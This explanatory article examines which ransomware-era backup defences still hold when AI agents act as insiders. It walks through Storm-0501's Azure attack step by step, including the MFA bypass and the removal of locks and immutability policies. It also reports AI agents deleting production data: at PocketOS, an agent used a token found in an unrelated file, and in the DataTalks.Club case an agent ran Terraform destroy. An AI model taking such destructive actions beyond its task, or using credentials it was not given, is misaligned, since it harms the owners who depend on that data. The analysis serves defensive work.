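# AI Agents as Insiders: Which Ransomware-Era Backup Defences Still Work

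## What do "insider", "privilege" and "immutable backup" mean?

A backup is a copy of data that an organisation keeps so that it can restore the original after a loss. Organisations first kept backups against failed disks, fires and human mistakes. Then came ransomware attacks, in which criminals break into a network, encrypt the victim's files and demand payment for the key. A victim who can restore from backups has much less reason to pay, so the criminals began finding and destroying the backups first. Much of the current advice on protecting backups is a response to these attacks.

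An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software, often without a person approving each step. It needs working accounts to do useful work, so it may start with the access that a ransomware gang has to gain, and clearing out old storage may be part of its job. In computer security, an insider is an actor with authorised access whose use of it causes harm, while an outsider has to obtain access first. How much damage either can do depends on how a computer system checks identity, what it then permits, and where the backup copies are.

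### Credentials and permissions

A computer system checks who sent each request and what that sender may do. A credential, such as a password, proves the sender's identity. Programs more often use a token, a long string of characters that the system issues and accepts in place of a password. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "backup operator", that a person or program takes on for a while. A server can also have a role, which lets every program running on it use the role's permissions without anyone having typed or stored a password.

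A system that receives a valid token cannot tell who is holding it. CyberDefenders' *Insider Threats*, a training company's glossary entry, gives the example of a finance clerk who clicks a link and gives away a session token, which keeps a user logged in. The attacker can then do everything the clerk can do. The attacker is still an outsider by the definition above, because the access came from somebody else, but the system treats them as the clerk.

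A permission is a rule that lets an identity perform a specific action on a specific resource, such as letting a program read a table. Engineers call an account privileged when its permissions go well beyond ordinary use, typically because it can delete things or change what other accounts may do. The usual advice is "least privilege", which means granting only the permissions a task needs. This is harder than it sounds, as a small example shows.

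Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a database at a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers and storage. The owner sets up a program that compiles a sales report every night and gives it one permission, to read the orders. Two years ago, an engineer gave the server it runs on a role that can create and delete disks, which she needed for an afternoon to move the shop's data. The server still has that role. It also has a settings file containing the database administrator's password, which any program on the server can read. So the reporting program can read the orders, rewrite them, or delete the disk that holds them.

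An actor's effective permissions are everything it can do with the credentials it was given and with any others it can read or obtain. The reporting program gained the power to destroy the shop's records through three separate decisions, each reasonable when it was made, though nobody intended that result. Anyone who looked up the program's own permissions would see only the result of the first decision.

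Privilege escalation means gaining more permissions than one started with. Intruders do it by exploiting a software flaw or finding an exposed password. Whether the reporting program escalates when it opens the settings file depends on the baseline. It gains more than the owner granted, but its effective permissions don't change, because it could already read the password on the first night. Effective permissions are the useful baseline for anyone worried about backups.

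### Two ways to delete a database

Cloud services have two kinds of interface. The data plane reads and writes the contents of resources such as disks and databases. The control plane creates, configures and deletes the resources themselves.

Deleting the shop's 2019 orders happens entirely in the data plane. Someone sends the database a command to delete those rows. The database checks whether the sender may delete from that table, removes the rows and records the change in its log. An engineer can often use the log to work out what was deleted. The rest of the table is unaffected.

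Now suppose someone deletes the disk that holds the database. That request goes to the cloud provider's management interface, where software checks whether the sender is allowed to delete disks in this account. It doesn't check the database's separate list of users or what the disk contains. Deleting the disk destroys every year's orders and the log. A program that isn't allowed to delete a single row can still delete the whole disk if it has the right permission in the control plane.

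Someone can delete a cloud disk with a software request, without removing a physical drive, because the disk is largely defined in software. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026), in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe cloud storage as a set of services that are "completely software-defined". They add that this software layer has made storage more complicated to manage and configuration errors more likely, which fits the forgotten role on the shop's server.

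Making and deleting backups are usually control-plane operations too, so a credential that manages disks may also manage their backups unless somebody has separated the two. In notes on storage security, the blogger shannonhung counts a third "data protection plane" for snapshots, backups and archives, and says that more separation between the planes generally makes data safer. The two-plane division is more common, but the third plane is a useful reminder that permission to run a database need not include permission to erase its backups.

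### Snapshots, backups and immutability

A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment. It is quick to make, partly because many systems store only what has changed since the previous snapshot. But a snapshot often depends on the storage system it came from, and on some services, deleting a disk also deletes its snapshots. "Backup" is the better word for a copy that can survive the loss of the original. A snapshot copied elsewhere can serve as a backup.

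Replication keeps a second copy of the data, called a replica or mirror, continuously in step with the first. Chandramouli and Hibbard list replication and mirroring beside point-in-time copies among the usual cloud storage services, and a buyer could easily take them for substitutes. A mirror helps when a disk fails, but when someone deletes the 2019 orders, they disappear from the mirror too, usually within moments.

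The retention period is how long an organisation keeps each copy. The shop might keep nightly backups for thirty days. An ordinary backup system deletes each copy on day thirty-one, but an administrator can delete it on day three. With an immutable backup, nobody can change or delete the copy until its retention period ends.

A definition of an immutable backup needs to cover deletion as well as modification. Everpure's *What Is an Immutable Backup*, a storage vendor's page, describes immutable snapshots in terms of preventing any modification to a point-in-time copy for a defined period. Read narrowly, that would include a copy that withstands an attempt to encrypt it but that an administrator can still delete. Even when the lock covers deletion, products differ in how strictly they apply it to the most powerful accounts.

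It also matters who controls the place where the copy is kept. A trust domain is the set of systems that one administrator account or identity system can control. Storing backups far away protects them against fire and flood, but it doesn't limit which accounts can delete them. If the shop keeps its backups in another country but the same administrator login opens both places, the original and the copy share a trust domain, and one stolen or misused credential can reach both. Backups in the building next door are outside the shop's trust domain if they are under a separate login that none of its staff hold.

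### The official definitions of an insider

In the United States, the vocabulary of insiders developed around protecting secrets. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduce. The order mainly concerned classified information on government computer networks. It created an interagency Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to develop a government-wide programme for deterring, detecting and mitigating insider threats.

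The definition of an insider threat soon widened beyond national security. A National Insider Threat Task Force fact sheet still describes a threat to US national security from someone who "misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly," authorised access to a government resource. But the Task Force's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016), a guide for organisations of all sizes, treats any employer as a possible victim. NIST's online glossary gives three versions of the definition, one of them broad enough to cover harm to any organisation's operations and assets, and all three include "wittingly or unwittingly".

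Companies are most likely to meet the definitions used by two other bodies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives its definitions in *Defining Insider Threats*. CERT, a division of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insiders since 2001, and *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) sets out its terms.

| Source | Who is an insider | State of mind | Harm to |
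|---|---|---|---|
| National Insider Threat Task Force | Any person with authorised access to an organisation's resources | "wittingly or unwittingly" | The organisation, including its systems and its normal business |
| CISA | Any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources | "wittingly or unwittingly"; in another passage, "intentionally or unintentionally" | Mission, people, facilities, information, equipment, networks, systems |
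| Osterritter (CERT) | An employee, contractor or other business partner who has or had authorised access to critical assets | "maliciously or unintentionally" | The organisation, in any way that could affect it negatively |

All three bodies count people who mean no harm as insider threats, as well as the traitors and thieves the term suggests in everyday speech. CISA divides the unintentional cases into negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, and accident, where someone mistypes an address and emails a confidential document to a competitor. The clerk who gave away the session token falls under accident. The CISA and CERT definitions cover anyone who "has or had" authorized access, so a former employee whose account still works remains an insider.

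CERT's wording doesn't clearly cover an engineer who deliberately deletes a disk in the honest belief that nobody needs it, because the engineer acts without malice but the deletion is not an accident. The natural reading is that "unintentionally" refers to the harm rather than the act, so the engineer is covered. A diagram in Osterritter's slides avoids the ambiguity by using "Intentionally or Unintentionally" instead. The case matters because an AI agent that deletes storage to finish a task looks much more like this engineer than like a thief.

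*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reduces the definitions to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can do damage, whether or not the insider intends it. It also notes that most of the official frameworks refer to "a person", which leaves room for dispute over whether software can qualify.

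### Four questions that make a threat model

The word "insider" is too broad to plan with on its own. Security engineers work from a threat model, which states who might cause harm, what access and knowledge they start with, and what they can do next. For backups, four questions cover most of what a threat model needs, and I'll use the shop as the example again.

Insiders differ from outsiders in the access they start with and in what they know. An administrator who was dismissed last week but whose account is still open starts with full access, while a stranger on the internet starts with none. The administrator also knows which account holds the backups. The stranger has to search for it, which takes time and leaves traces in the logs.

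The actor's motive matters just as much. The dismissed administrator may bear a grudge and attack the backups to make the damage last. An engineer who is trying to cut the monthly storage bill means no harm and will delete the backups only if they look unnecessary. Her motive makes her less dangerous on most days, but it also means that she shows none of the warning signs listed for employers in the Task Force's guide, such as anger or odd working hours.

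The last factor is speed. A person who reads each screen and thinks before the next step may need minutes or hours to delete a shop's storage, while a script that already has the list of disks can send every deletion request in seconds. Anyone else has only the time between the first deletion and the last to notice and step in.

The official definitions address only some of these questions. They require authorised access, which answers the first, and CISA's mention of "knowledge" partly addresses the second. They allow any motive, and none of them mentions speed. Two actors can therefore both be insiders by every official definition and still call for quite different precautions.

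The Task Force's 2016 guide warns that many institutions have gates, guards, access controls and firewalls but are still vulnerable to an insider who steals or destroys critical data. Its only advice on backups is that organisations already keeping them in case of disaster should check that they are "secure from tampering", since they could then also protect against a malicious insider. An organisation that expects strangers will spend its money on keeping them out and spotting any who search the network, but to protect against someone with a valid login, it has to limit what that login can destroy and keep at least one copy where the login does not work.

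## What does the ransomware threat model assume about the attacker?

Most advice on ransomware assumes the attacker is a criminal who starts with no account at the victim organisation and has to work towards the backups. An attack by Storm-0501, which Microsoft described step by step in August 2025, shows how much work that can take. Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that has targeted US school districts and healthcare organisations since 2021. Dark Reading's *Sloppy Entra ID Credentials Attract Hybrid Cloud Ransomware* reports that the group once relied on buying access from brokers, who break into networks and sell the way in. By 2024, according to Microsoft's *Storm-0501 ransomware attacks expanding to hybrid cloud environments* (2024), it was exploiting weak credentials and over-privileged accounts to cross from a victim's own computers into its cloud services.

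In the 2025 attack, Storm-0501 copied the victim's data out of the cloud, used the cloud provider's own management functions to delete the originals and many of the backups, and then demanded money. The group did not use the usual file-encrypting program.

### From the office network to the cloud

The victim was a large company with several subsidiaries. Each subsidiary kept its users, computers and passwords in its own domain in Active Directory, a Microsoft directory that runs on a company's own servers. The domains trusted one another, so an account in one could reach resources in the others. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the subsidiaries had separate tenants, which are private areas with their own user directories. Synchronisation servers copied accounts from the Active Directory domains to the cloud directories so that staff could use the same password in both.

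Microsoft's account begins when the intruders were already administrators of one office domain, and doesn't cover how they first got in. They checked which machines ran Microsoft's security software, apparently so they could work from machines without it. Only one of the domains they had compromised had the software on many machines. They took over a synchronisation server that the software did not monitor, and imitated one of the directory's own servers to request other users' stored password data.

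The intruders used the synchronisation server's cloud account to list the tenant's users, roles and resources. Then they tried to sign in as several privileged users. They seem to have had the right passwords, but the tenant also required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, and every attempt failed.

The intruders went back to the office network, crossed into another domain and took over a second synchronisation server, which fed a different tenant. There they found a non-human account with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful role in the cloud directory. Nobody had registered a second factor for it. The intruders reset its password in the office directory, and the synchronisation server copied the new password to the cloud. When they signed in, the cloud service prompted them to register a second factor, and they registered their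 own.

The last obstacle was the tenant's rule that sign-ins to Azure's management site had to come from computers enrolled in both the office and cloud directories. The intruders' sign-ins failed from several machines that didn't qualify, and they kept moving to other machines until they reached a server that did.

The company had separate directories for its offices and its cloud, but anyone who could reset that password in the office directory could become an administrator in the cloud. Microsoft now advises customers to create administrator accounts in the cloud with no ties to the office directory.

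### Deletion, and the data that survived it

Once they were Global Administrators, the intruders first gave themselves a way back in by registering their own tenant as a trusted source of sign-ins, which let them sign in as almost any user. Their role covered the user directory but not yet the company's storage. However, Azure lets a Global Administrator take the power to assign roles across all of the company's subscriptions, the units into which Azure groups a customer's resources. The intruders used this power to make themselves Owner of every subscription they could reach, which let them change or delete almost anything in those subscriptions.

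The attackers then searched for sensitive data and the company's backups. They also learned which storage was protected against deletion. After opening storage accounts to the internet and taking the access keys, they copied the contents to their own servers.

The intruders then mass-deleted snapshots, restore points for virtual machines, and containers in the backup vaults, but they concentrated on storage accounts, the top-level containers for a customer's files. They made all of these deletion attempts through control-plane requests. Resource locks and immutability policies blocked some of them. A resource lock prevents anyone, even someone with permission to delete the resource, from deleting it until the lock is removed. An immutability policy is an Azure setting that prevents stored data from being changed or deleted. The intruders tried to delete these protections, succeeded with a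 number of them, and resumed deleting storage.

Some immutability policies prevented deletion, so the intruders tried to encrypt the storage they protected. They created a key in a new Azure key vault, encrypted the data with it and deleted the key. This didn't work as extortion, because Azure keeps a deleted key recoverable for 90 days by default ("soft delete"), so the customer can retrieve the key and read the data. The group then used a compromised account to contact the victim on Microsoft Teams and demand a ransom. Microsoft doesn't say whether the victim paid or how long the attack took.

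This is Microsoft's account of an attack on its own product, and it recommends many of Microsoft's security services, but it gives an unusually complete sequence of events. The attack was unusual, but Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure* that other groups were likely to adopt the technique.

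### Five assumptions about the attacker

A defender who plans for attacks like this one expects an attacker who starts outside, must gain privileges and search for the backups, wants payment, and leaves unusual traces. Evidence from other cases supports some of these expectations better than others.

Ransomware attackers nearly always start outside the organisation they attack. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response business, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. In 30% of its ransomware cases, another criminal group had already broken in and passed on the access. Intruders exploited a software flaw in 27% and guessed passwords by brute force in 20%. Stolen credentials and compromised websites accounted for 10% each. Insiders have no category of their own, so they can account for at most the 3% listed as "other". Mandiant also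 found criminals bribing contractors for company credentials, but it describes those cases as data theft and attempted extortion.

Ransomware attackers usually need to gain privileges after they break in. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the ransomware cases that Mandiant handled in 2025, calls access to highly privileged accounts "a critical step" because it lets intruders disable antivirus software, delete backups and spread their ransomware. But an intruder can skip this step by stealing a credential that already has the necessary privileges. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes a more recent attack, in which a group that Microsoft calls Storm-3168 used two service principals, which are identities that let applications use cloud resources. One of them already held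 roles that allowed it to delete storage accounts. The attacker used it to attempt more than 100 deletions in about seven minutes, and most of the targeted accounts were deleted.

How Storm-3168 got the credentials is unknown. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* reports that an employee of the victim had posted the credentials of one of the two identities on a public GitHub page, but Microsoft could not establish whether the attacker had found them there. Either way, the attacker was an outsider who held an application's access and did not need to escalate privileges. Clubic adds that Microsoft considers the attack the work of AI agents, which suggests that AI can act for outside attackers as well as be an insider.

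Storm-3168 still had to explore the victim's cloud. One of its two identities made more than 300 successful requests for information over about fifteen and a half hours, far longer than the destruction took. Attackers also commonly explore in older kinds of ransomware attack. Sadayappan and colleagues found network-scanning tools in about half of the 2025 intrusions. Mandiant describes intruders reading the consoles and internal documentation of backup systems to learn where the copies were and how the victim had encrypted them.

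A criminal who wants a ransom needs something to sell, which is why Storm-0501 copied the data before deleting it. The criminal also eventually has to contact the victim. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Sadayappan and colleagues describe a case in which the intruders searched the victim's files for the words "cyber insurance", possibly to work out how much to ask for. An AI agent that deletes storage to finish a task has no reason to keep a copy that the owner could buy back.

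Payment is also why criminals attack backups, and recent figures suggest that backups have been costing them money. Sadayappan and colleagues cite the security company Unit 42, which reported that nearly half of ransomware victims restored their data from backup in 2024, up from about 28% in 2023 and 11% in 2022. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Trends*, based on hundreds of extortion cases, reports that the share of victims who paid fell to 20% in 2025, the lowest on record. Veeam sells backup software, so it has an interest in concluding that backups work, but its figures are consistent with Unit 42's.

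The last expectation, that attackers leave unusual traces, needs the most qualification. Storm-0501 did leave some, by repeatedly failing to sign in and by using a synchronisation account in unusual ways. Microsoft points out that this account usually performs the same few actions from one machine, so any departure is worth investigating. Microsoft also lists alerts for almost every stage of the attack.

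Many of the individual steps in a ransomware attack look normal, however. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence arm, found in its review of 2025 that the three tools ransomware actors used most were Remote Desktop, PowerShell and PsExec, all of which administrators use daily. Talos says the difference lies in how people use them, and that using them to move between systems and expand access should raise suspicion. A single login or command often looks like an administrator's, so a defender's best chance of recognising an outsider may come from the route the person takes between systems. This works only if the security team monitors the machines along that route, and at Storm-0501's victim it monitored few of them.

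### How much time does the attack take?

In 9% of the incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2025, one criminal group specialised in getting into the victim's systems and a different group did the rest. *M-Trends 2026* reports a median of 22 seconds between the first group's earliest activity in those systems and the second group's, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The 22 seconds covers only the handover between the groups, though it is easy to mistake for the speed of a ransomware attack.

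The gap is now so short largely because the first group often installs the second group's software automatically during the break-in. That software may then sit idle until somebody uses it. In one case, the hand-off took about 70 minutes, and the second group began working by hand some 45 minutes later. It then stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. In another case, a security team already on alert stopped the second group within two hours of its arrival. The team had much more than 22 seconds to respond, but it had to recognise a minor-looking infection as urgent.

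The other figure is 14 days, the median dwell time. Mandiant defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present before anyone detects them. The 14-day median is up from 11 days in 2024 and covers intrusions of every type, including espionage, where the median was 122 days. The ransomware median was nine days. It was five when the attacker announced the intrusion, eight when an outside body such as the police reported it, and 12 when the victim's own staff found it.

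Dwell time depends on defenders as well as attackers, because it ends when somebody notices the intrusion. The five-day figure is probably the best guide to how long a completed attack takes, because an attacker usually makes contact after doing the damage. Mandiant writes that ransomware groups have "collapsed" their dwell times and frequently seize administrative control within hours. Gaining control within hours is compatible with a median dwell time of nine days, since intruders may spend the remaining time stealing data. But a collapse in dwell times is hard to reconcile with the report's own numbers, which show that victims detected 56.5% of ransomware intrusions within a week in 2024 and 48.1% in 2025.

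An organisation that expects an outside attacker can reasonably hope for some days to notice the intrusion, whether the right number is five or nine. This assumes the intruder has things to do before the destruction starts.

### Recovery denial

Mandiant uses the term "recovery denial" for an attacker's deliberate destruction of the victim's means of restoring data. Besides deleting backups, attackers target identity services, such as Active Directory, because a company that can't trust its logins can't safely rebuild its systems. They also target the software that manages virtual machines, the simulated computers on which many companies run their servers. Encrypting that software can leave a company unable to run its systems even though the physical hardware still works.

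In one of Mandiant's cases, intruders broke into the servers that managed a company's backups and decrypted the credentials stored there. They used those credentials to get into the company's storage systems and cloud accounts and erase millions of backup objects. The backup system needed that access to do its job, so it effectively had permission to destroy every copy it had made.

Immutable storage doesn't fully solve the problem. In another case, intruders deleted the configuration of a company's backup server. The backup data survived on immutable storage, but the company could no longer reach it through the backup software and needed lengthy help from the vendor before it could start restoring. Sadayappan and colleagues describe a more drastic method, in which intruders gained access to the remote-management controls of the machines in a backup cluster, started the machines from a different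 operating system and overwrote the original one, making the backups inaccessible.

Veeam reports that attackers also tamper with backup schedules and policies in ways a company might not notice until it tried to restore. If the shop's nightly backups had stopped three weeks before an attack, its newest immutable copy would be three weeks old.

Ransomware groups seem to have added recovery denial to data theft, as Storm-0501 did. Mandiant says their primary objective has shifted from data theft to recovery denial, but that is probably too strong. Sadayappan and colleagues found confirmed or suspected data theft in about 77% of the ransomware intrusions among Mandiant's own cases in 2025, up from about 57% the year before. A victim who can restore everything may still pay to keep stolen files private. Without anything to restore from, the choice is to "pay or rebuild", as Mandiant vice president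 Kutscher (2026) puts it.

### The attacker ends as an administrator

The ransomware threat model usually assumes an outside attacker, but by the time Storm-0501 began deleting storage, it had the same powers as the company's most trusted staff. Azure carried out its requests because they came from an account with the Owner role. A dismissed administrator whose account still worked could have sent the same requests on the first day, without having to find an unprotected account or a suitable server.

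The ransomware model therefore already assumes that the attacker has an insider's powers by the last stage. Preparing properly for that stage also prepares an organisation for much of what an authorised actor could do, but only making the earlier stages difficult does not.

Early-stage defences stop an attacker from getting administrative credentials, or detect the attacker trying to get them. Last-stage defences limit what someone who has those credentials can destroy. Storm-0501 faced both kinds of defence, and the results were very different.

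| Defence | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor sign-in, first tenant | Early | Stopped every attempt to sign in as a privileged user |
| Multi-factor sign-in, second tenant | Early | Failed, because the intruders registered their own second factor |
| Rule limiting sign-ins to enrolled computers | Early | Delayed the intruders until they found a suitable server |
| Security software on office machines | Early | Covered too few machines to stop them |
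| Resource locks | Last | Blocked some deletions, until the intruders removed a number of the locks |
| Immutability policies | Last | Some held; the intruders deleted others |
| Delayed deletion of encryption keys | Last | Kept the deleted key recoverable |

Multi-factor sign-in has the best single result among the early defences, but it made no difference after the intruders became Owner, and it does not stop an AI agent that starts with working access. Resource locks do little to keep anyone out of a network. Microsoft describes them as protection against accidental deletion, and they often only delayed intruders who were deleting on purpose and had the power to remove the locks. Immutability policies did better, but Storm-0501 could delete some of them, so the name of a defence is a poor guide to its strength.

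These results are a reason to judge the two groups of defences separately. In a single score for "ransomware readiness", a strong perimeter would make up for backups that any administrator can erase. Mandiant makes a similar point with a chart that plots how hard it is for an attacker to move through a company's systems against how reliably the company can recover. It labels a company "Fragile Prevention" if it is hard to break into but has no isolated or immutable copies, and warns that such a company may be unable to recover from a single bypass of its controls. The company may go for years without a successful intrusion and regard its backups as safe, but giving an AI agent an administrator's credentials bypasses those controls without an intrusion.

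The last-stage results also carry over to other actors better than the early ones do. Storm-0501 wanted to destroy the data, and when a deletion failed, it looked for the protection responsible and tried to remove it. Withstanding that is usually harder than withstanding a mistaken deletion. The early defences faced an intruder who needed credentials, so their record is weak evidence of how they would perform against an actor who already has them.

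## How have AI agents destroyed data with credentials they could already use?

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent that the company used for software development deleted the production database its customers depended on. The agent used a valid token for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, and nobody had broken into either company.

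PocketOS and Railway have both published first-hand accounts. PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, before he knew whether Railway could recover anything. In it, he blames two suppliers for the loss. Railway published Abdelwahab's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on its blog after the recovery.

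### One request to Railway

The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes without affecting customers. According to Crane, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a cloud disk. He doesn't say exactly what failed to match.

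Deleting a Railway volume requires a token. Crane says the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. He had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but it gave full control of everything in the account. The agent sent Railway a single delete request with the token and a volume's ID, and Railway immediately deleted the production volume.

Crane says this took nine seconds. He also calls it a "9-second API call" (an API lets programs send requests to a service), so the figure seems to leave out the time the agent spent finding the token.

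Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's *Backups* documentation page lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among the feature's known limitations. Customers can schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups, and Railway keeps the monthly ones for 89 days, but each backup stores only what differs from the volume and the other backups. They are closer to snapshots than to copies that can survive the loss of the original. Using all three schedules would not have helped PocketOS, because the same deletion would have removed every backup.

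The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

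### The recovery

Early reports, including TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, described the data as lost. They followed Crane's post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. On 27 April he announced that Railway's chief executive had messaged him to say the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) corrected the outlet's earlier story and described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back.

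Railway almost certainly restored the data from copies it held offsite, though Abdelwahab doesn't say so outright. He says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" away from its main systems for every customer, including those who never set up backups. He also says that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which leaves it unclear whether Railway's systems had already erased them. Either way, PocketOS couldn't see or restore the surviving copy itself and had to wait for Railway's staff to restore it. Crane's angry post shows that he hadn't known such a copy existed.

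### What each side blamed

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules for the agent. Crane stresses that he was paying for the most capable model on sale, because he expected people to say he should have used a better one. He concludes that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the provider's systems have to do the enforcing. One of the rules he says the agent broke forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git tracks versions of code, so the rule doesn't literally cover a request to delete a cloud disk, although whoever wrote it surely meant it to.

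He criticised Railway's design because the API required no confirmation, the backups were in the volume they were supposed to protect, and a token made for domains could delete a database. He also objected that Railway had promoted a new way to connect AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion.

Abdelwahab concedes much of this. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older API route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. He says Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that this one had the broadest scope available. He admits that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

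Abdelwahab and Crane can both be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where the holder can act, whereas Crane wanted a token that limited what the holder could do. A token for managing the live service's web addresses would probably have needed access to the production environment anyway, so unless Railway could also limit it to managing domains, its holder might still have been able to delete the production volume.

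Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a Railway service that offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's disk. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The PocketOS agent could read files and run ordinary commands, and it sent its request with a general-purpose command. Adding a safer connection would not have removed the old token from the file.

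Neither account covers PocketOS's own part in the incident in much depth. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known how much it could do. That is believable, but the company still kept a credential where an agent working on something else could read it.

### How much rests on the agent's explanation?

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and he calls its reply a confession in his title. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked whether another environment used the same volume, and had acted to "fix" the credential mismatch without being asked to delete anything.

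An AI agent's explanation of why it destroyed data is weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain a past action writes a plausible account from the conversation in front of it, and it has no separate record of its reasons. The explanation fits the events, but it would probably also have sounded convincing if the cause had been something else.

Both companies say that the agent found a stored token with access to the whole account and that a single authenticated request deleted the volume. Crane is the only first-hand source for the staging task and for what he had asked the agent to do. Abdelwahab also says that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but he is probably repeating Crane, because Railway could see only the request that reached its servers. The only evidence for the agent's mistaken belief about staging is the text the agent wrote.

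Some press reports got the sequence of events wrong. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent was working on "infrastructure optimisation", had been granted access to Railway by PocketOS, and misread a command to clean up unused resources. TechSpot also says PocketOS allowed the agent to work with production-level access. Both first-hand accounts instead say the agent found the token, which changes whether its access counts as authorised.

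### Was the token the agent's to use?

Nobody gave the agent the Railway token for its staging task. If PocketOS had listed the permissions the task required, the list would not have included production storage. By that standard, the agent escalated its privileges when it picked up the token. But the agent could read the file containing the token from the start, so its effective permissions already allowed it to delete the production database before it ran into the credential mismatch, much as the online shop's reporting program could already delete the orders.

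Under the first standard, an investigator would look for fault in the agent's conduct. A contractor who used a password from an unrelated folder to delete a client's disk would have a lot to explain, even if the folder was unlocked. Under the second, the investigator would look at how the company handled its credentials, because the danger existed from the day Crane saved the token on a machine where agents worked.

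The search for a token is also the only part of the PocketOS case that resembles the work an intruder must do before an attack. The table compares the case with the stages of Storm-0501's 2025 cloud extortion attack, which Microsoft described.

| Stage | Storm-0501, 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | The intruders already ran one office domain when Microsoft's account begins | Absent: the company itself was running the agent |
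| Finding a credential | Tried several privileged users, then found an administrator account without a second factor | Partly present: the agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file |
| Passing sign-in checks | Registered their own second factor and looked for an enrolled computer | Absent: the token was enough |
| Raising privileges | Made themselves Owner of every subscription they could reach | Absent: the token already covered the whole account |
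| Securing a way back | Registered their own tenant as a trusted source of sign-ins | Absent |
| Searching for backups | Mapped the company's storage, backups and protections | Absent from both accounts: the backups went with the volume |
| Copying the data out | Copied it to their own servers | Absent |
| Destroying data | Mass deletion through the control plane | Present: one control-plane request |
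| Removing protections | Deleted a number of locks and immutability policies | Absent: nothing stood in the way of the request |
| Demanding money | Contacted the victim on Microsoft Teams | Absent |

Storm-3168 also skipped several of these stages, but it still spent hours exploring its victim's cloud. The PocketOS agent already had a volume's ID when it sent the request. Neither account explains where the ID came from, although an agent working on a company's code and settings may well come across such details during routine work.

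### Agents whose owners gave them the access

In two other cases from 2026, the agent did not need to search for a credential because the owner had given it the power to destroy the data.

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online learning platform DataTalks.Club, was moving another of his websites to Amazon's cloud and wanted it to share DataTalks.Club's infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised against sharing, but he went ahead to avoid the cost and trouble of two setups. He had the agent run Terraform, a tool that builds or destroys cloud systems from a written description. Terraform uses a "state file" to track what already exists, and Grigorev had forgotten to supply it.

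Without the file, Terraform began building duplicates of existing resources. Grigorev stopped it halfway, asked the agent to identify the duplicates, and then uploaded the missing file. He expected the agent to finish clearing the duplicates first. Instead, it ran Terraform's "destroy" command so that it could rebuild everything correctly. The state file also described DataTalks.Club, so the command deleted both sites, a database with two and a half years of course records, and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data in about a day.

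Grigorev published the story himself and took much of the blame, which makes it one of the better-documented cases. He had asked the agent to clean up duplicates, but its command covered far more than that. He had also let it run destructive Terraform commands without checking each one. Financial Express' *‘Prompt like a 6-year-old’* quotes another founder, Varunram Ganesh, who mocked him for telling Claude to destroy something and being shocked when it did. Ganesh is right about the access Grigorev gave the agent, but less fair about the instruction.

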